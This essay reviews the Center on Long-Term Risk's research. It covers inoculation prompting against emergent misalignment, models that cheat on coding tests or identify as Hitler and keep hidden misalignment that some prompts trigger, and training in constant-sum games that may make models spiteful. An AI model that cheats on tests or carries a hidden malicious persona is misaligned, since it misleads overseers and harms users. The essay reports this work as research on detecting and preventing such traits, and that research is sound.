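The instruction probably works by making the bad example less surprising. A model trained on unexplained bad behaviour has to change in order to predict it, and the change may affect its whole character. If an instruction already accounts for the behaviour, the model needs to change much less. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Telling the model it was one of these characters worked as an inoculation only after it had learned what the names meant. Instructions that didn't describe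 the unwanted behaviour didn't work.

Inoculation can leave the trait hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) reports tests on models whose fine-tuning led them to identify as Hitler. One inoculation instruction reduced their misaligned answers only from 11 per cent to 6 per cent. Another reduced them to 2 per cent, but the figure rose to 13 per cent under some other instructions. When the researchers gave the model the original inoculation instruction again, it identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time. Some of the instructions that brought out bad behaviour looked harmless, including one that asked for a helpful and honest character.

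The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has worked on this weakness too. In one variant, the researchers include some clearly safe examples with ordinary instructions, which teaches the model that the bad behaviour belongs only with the inoculation instruction. In another, they strengthen the unwanted trait with an add-on to the model that they discard after training. CLR reports that the add-on produced fewer unexpected triggers, but that no version was best on every measure.

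AI companies took an interest in both lines of research. Anthropic did follow-up work on emergent misalignment, which OpenAI also studied, and tested inoculation by telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable. This made cheating much less likely to turn into wider misbehaviour, reducing the final misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. A commentary on this research, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation in training Claude. If so, a CLR project has probably influenced a leading AI product more directly than anything in the 2020 agenda.

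But Anthropic might have done this without CLR. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same technique at the same time through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and credited Tan and colleagues with the name. They tried the method in four settings. In one experiment, they trained a model on code that cheated on its tests, added a request for cheating to each example, and got a model that wrote code that didn't cheat. A third group published related work at about the same time.

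When several groups make the same discovery at once, the world probably loses little if one of them works on something else. The project may still have been worthwhile for CLR as a way to earn a reputation and train staff, which were explicit aims of the 2025 plan, but the project is weak evidence that CLR was the right group to do the research.

### Training that may produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) work on spite is more closely related to conflict. In its report on the subject, CLR defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some circumstances, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This includes an agent that wants revenge even when revenge deters nobody.

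Spite makes peaceful deals harder to find. In the earlier example, two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and war would on average give the stronger 40 and the weaker 20. Both prefer peace under any division that gives the stronger country between 40 and 80. If each country also gains half a point of satisfaction for every point the other loses, only divisions that give the stronger country between about 53 and 67 are better than war for both. If each gains a full point, the range shrinks to a single division, 60 to 40, and with any more spite, no division is better than war for both. Even when a deal exists, a narrow range is dangerous because a small mistake about the other side's strength is enough to miss it.

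An AI might become spiteful because a reputation for spite frightens rivals into giving way, because it learns from people who take revenge, or because it trains in constant-sum games, where the players' scores always add up to the same total. If two systems share 10 points, one that raises its own score from 5 to 6 lowers its rival's from 5 to 4. Training in such a game therefore gives the same reward to a system that wants to win and one that wants its rival to lose.

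A different situation can reveal which motive the system learned. Suppose it can choose either 5 points for each player or 4 for itself and none for its rival. A purely selfish system takes the 5 points, while a sufficiently spiteful one gives up a point to hurt its rival.

By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had investigated whether training language models on constant-sum games makes them spiteful more generally, but had not published the results. It had grants for this work from the Foresight Institute and from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which it had helped set up.

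The question matters because developers have good reasons to use such games. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by having them play two-player zero-sum language games against themselves, which improved their reasoning on other problems and produced unlimited training material without human supervision. A developer that wants a better reasoner might therefore choose the training that worries CLR. CLR has suggested replacing such games with tasks that teach the same abilities, or judging systems by their own scores instead of by whether they beat others. CLR accepts that it would have to show that these changes don't make the systems much less capable.

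If rivals notice that an AI has been made less spiteful, they may offer it worse deals because they think it won't retaliate. In their report, CLR researchers expected this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is. They thought that reducing spite was moderately more likely to do good than harm.

Other groups are now studying related questions. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reward training in games with several players turned initially cooperative models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers adapted a training method in which each agent takes account of what the others are learning, to make their models cooperative but hard to exploit. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), researchers strengthened internal features of a language model associated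 with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and tested its empathy, moral reasoning, honesty and behaviour. This kind of research doesn't require suffering-focused values. But other groups are still less likely than CLR to study whether a model has a hidden willingness to accept a loss in order to hurt someone, because selfishness is easier to notice and harms customers more.

### Did CLR reverse its choice?

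Around 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) argued that it could do more good by studying conflict than by joining the alignment field. But by 2026 most of its researchers were trying to understand and control how training shapes a model's character, which is alignment research under almost any definition. In CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Warncke explained that the group had moved from measuring dangerous traits to understanding and steering how they arise, and that it now also considered threats in which an AI creates suffering outside any conflict. This put more emphasis on spite, sadism and a taste for punishment.

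Warncke's reason was that CLR can't study the future systems it worries about and no single path to disaster seems especially likely, so it wants research that would teach it something useful in many scenarios. The 2020 agenda had concentrated on one family of paths, bargaining failures between powerful agents, and several of its ideas could work only if developers adopted them years later.

The aim has hardly changed. In 2021 Clifton had already included hostile motives among the causes of conflict and suggested that competition in training might produce them. The persona work also resembles the fail-safe measures that Gloor recommended in 2016, before conflict became the main subject. CLR would prefer an AI indifferent to people over a malicious one, even if neither does what its developers intended. Most alignment researchers would count both as failures and have less reason to care about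 the difference.

Learning these skills also did not have to end CLR's comparative advantage in conflict work. In the first version of the example, S could produce 2 units of alignment work or 4 of conflict work a year, and X gave up 2 units of alignment work for each unit of conflict work. S's alignment output could quadruple to 8 units a year before S gave up as much alignment work per unit of conflict work as X did. But if S neglected game theory while learning to train language models, its conflict output would fall and it would reach that point sooner.

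CLR shows signs of this strain. Of its eight summer fellows in 2026, six worked on personas and one worked on SPIs with a mentor from outside CLR. The persona stream also guided 15 people through outside mentoring projects. In July, CLR reported that its very limited capacity was holding back progress on SPIs. It was running a four-week course to attract more people to that work, mainly from fields such as game theory, economics and decision theory, and planned to hire some of them.

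On comparative advantage alone, this division of effort would be hard to defend. AI companies and several other groups already work on how models generalise, often with far more computing power, while almost nobody outside CLR and its former staff works on SPIs. But the persona research gives CLR contacts, published results and new recruits, which it needs if AI companies are to listen to its proposals about bargaining. In July CLR also said it would concentrate its persona work on malevolent characters and drop some of the more general questions that other researchers were already pursuing.
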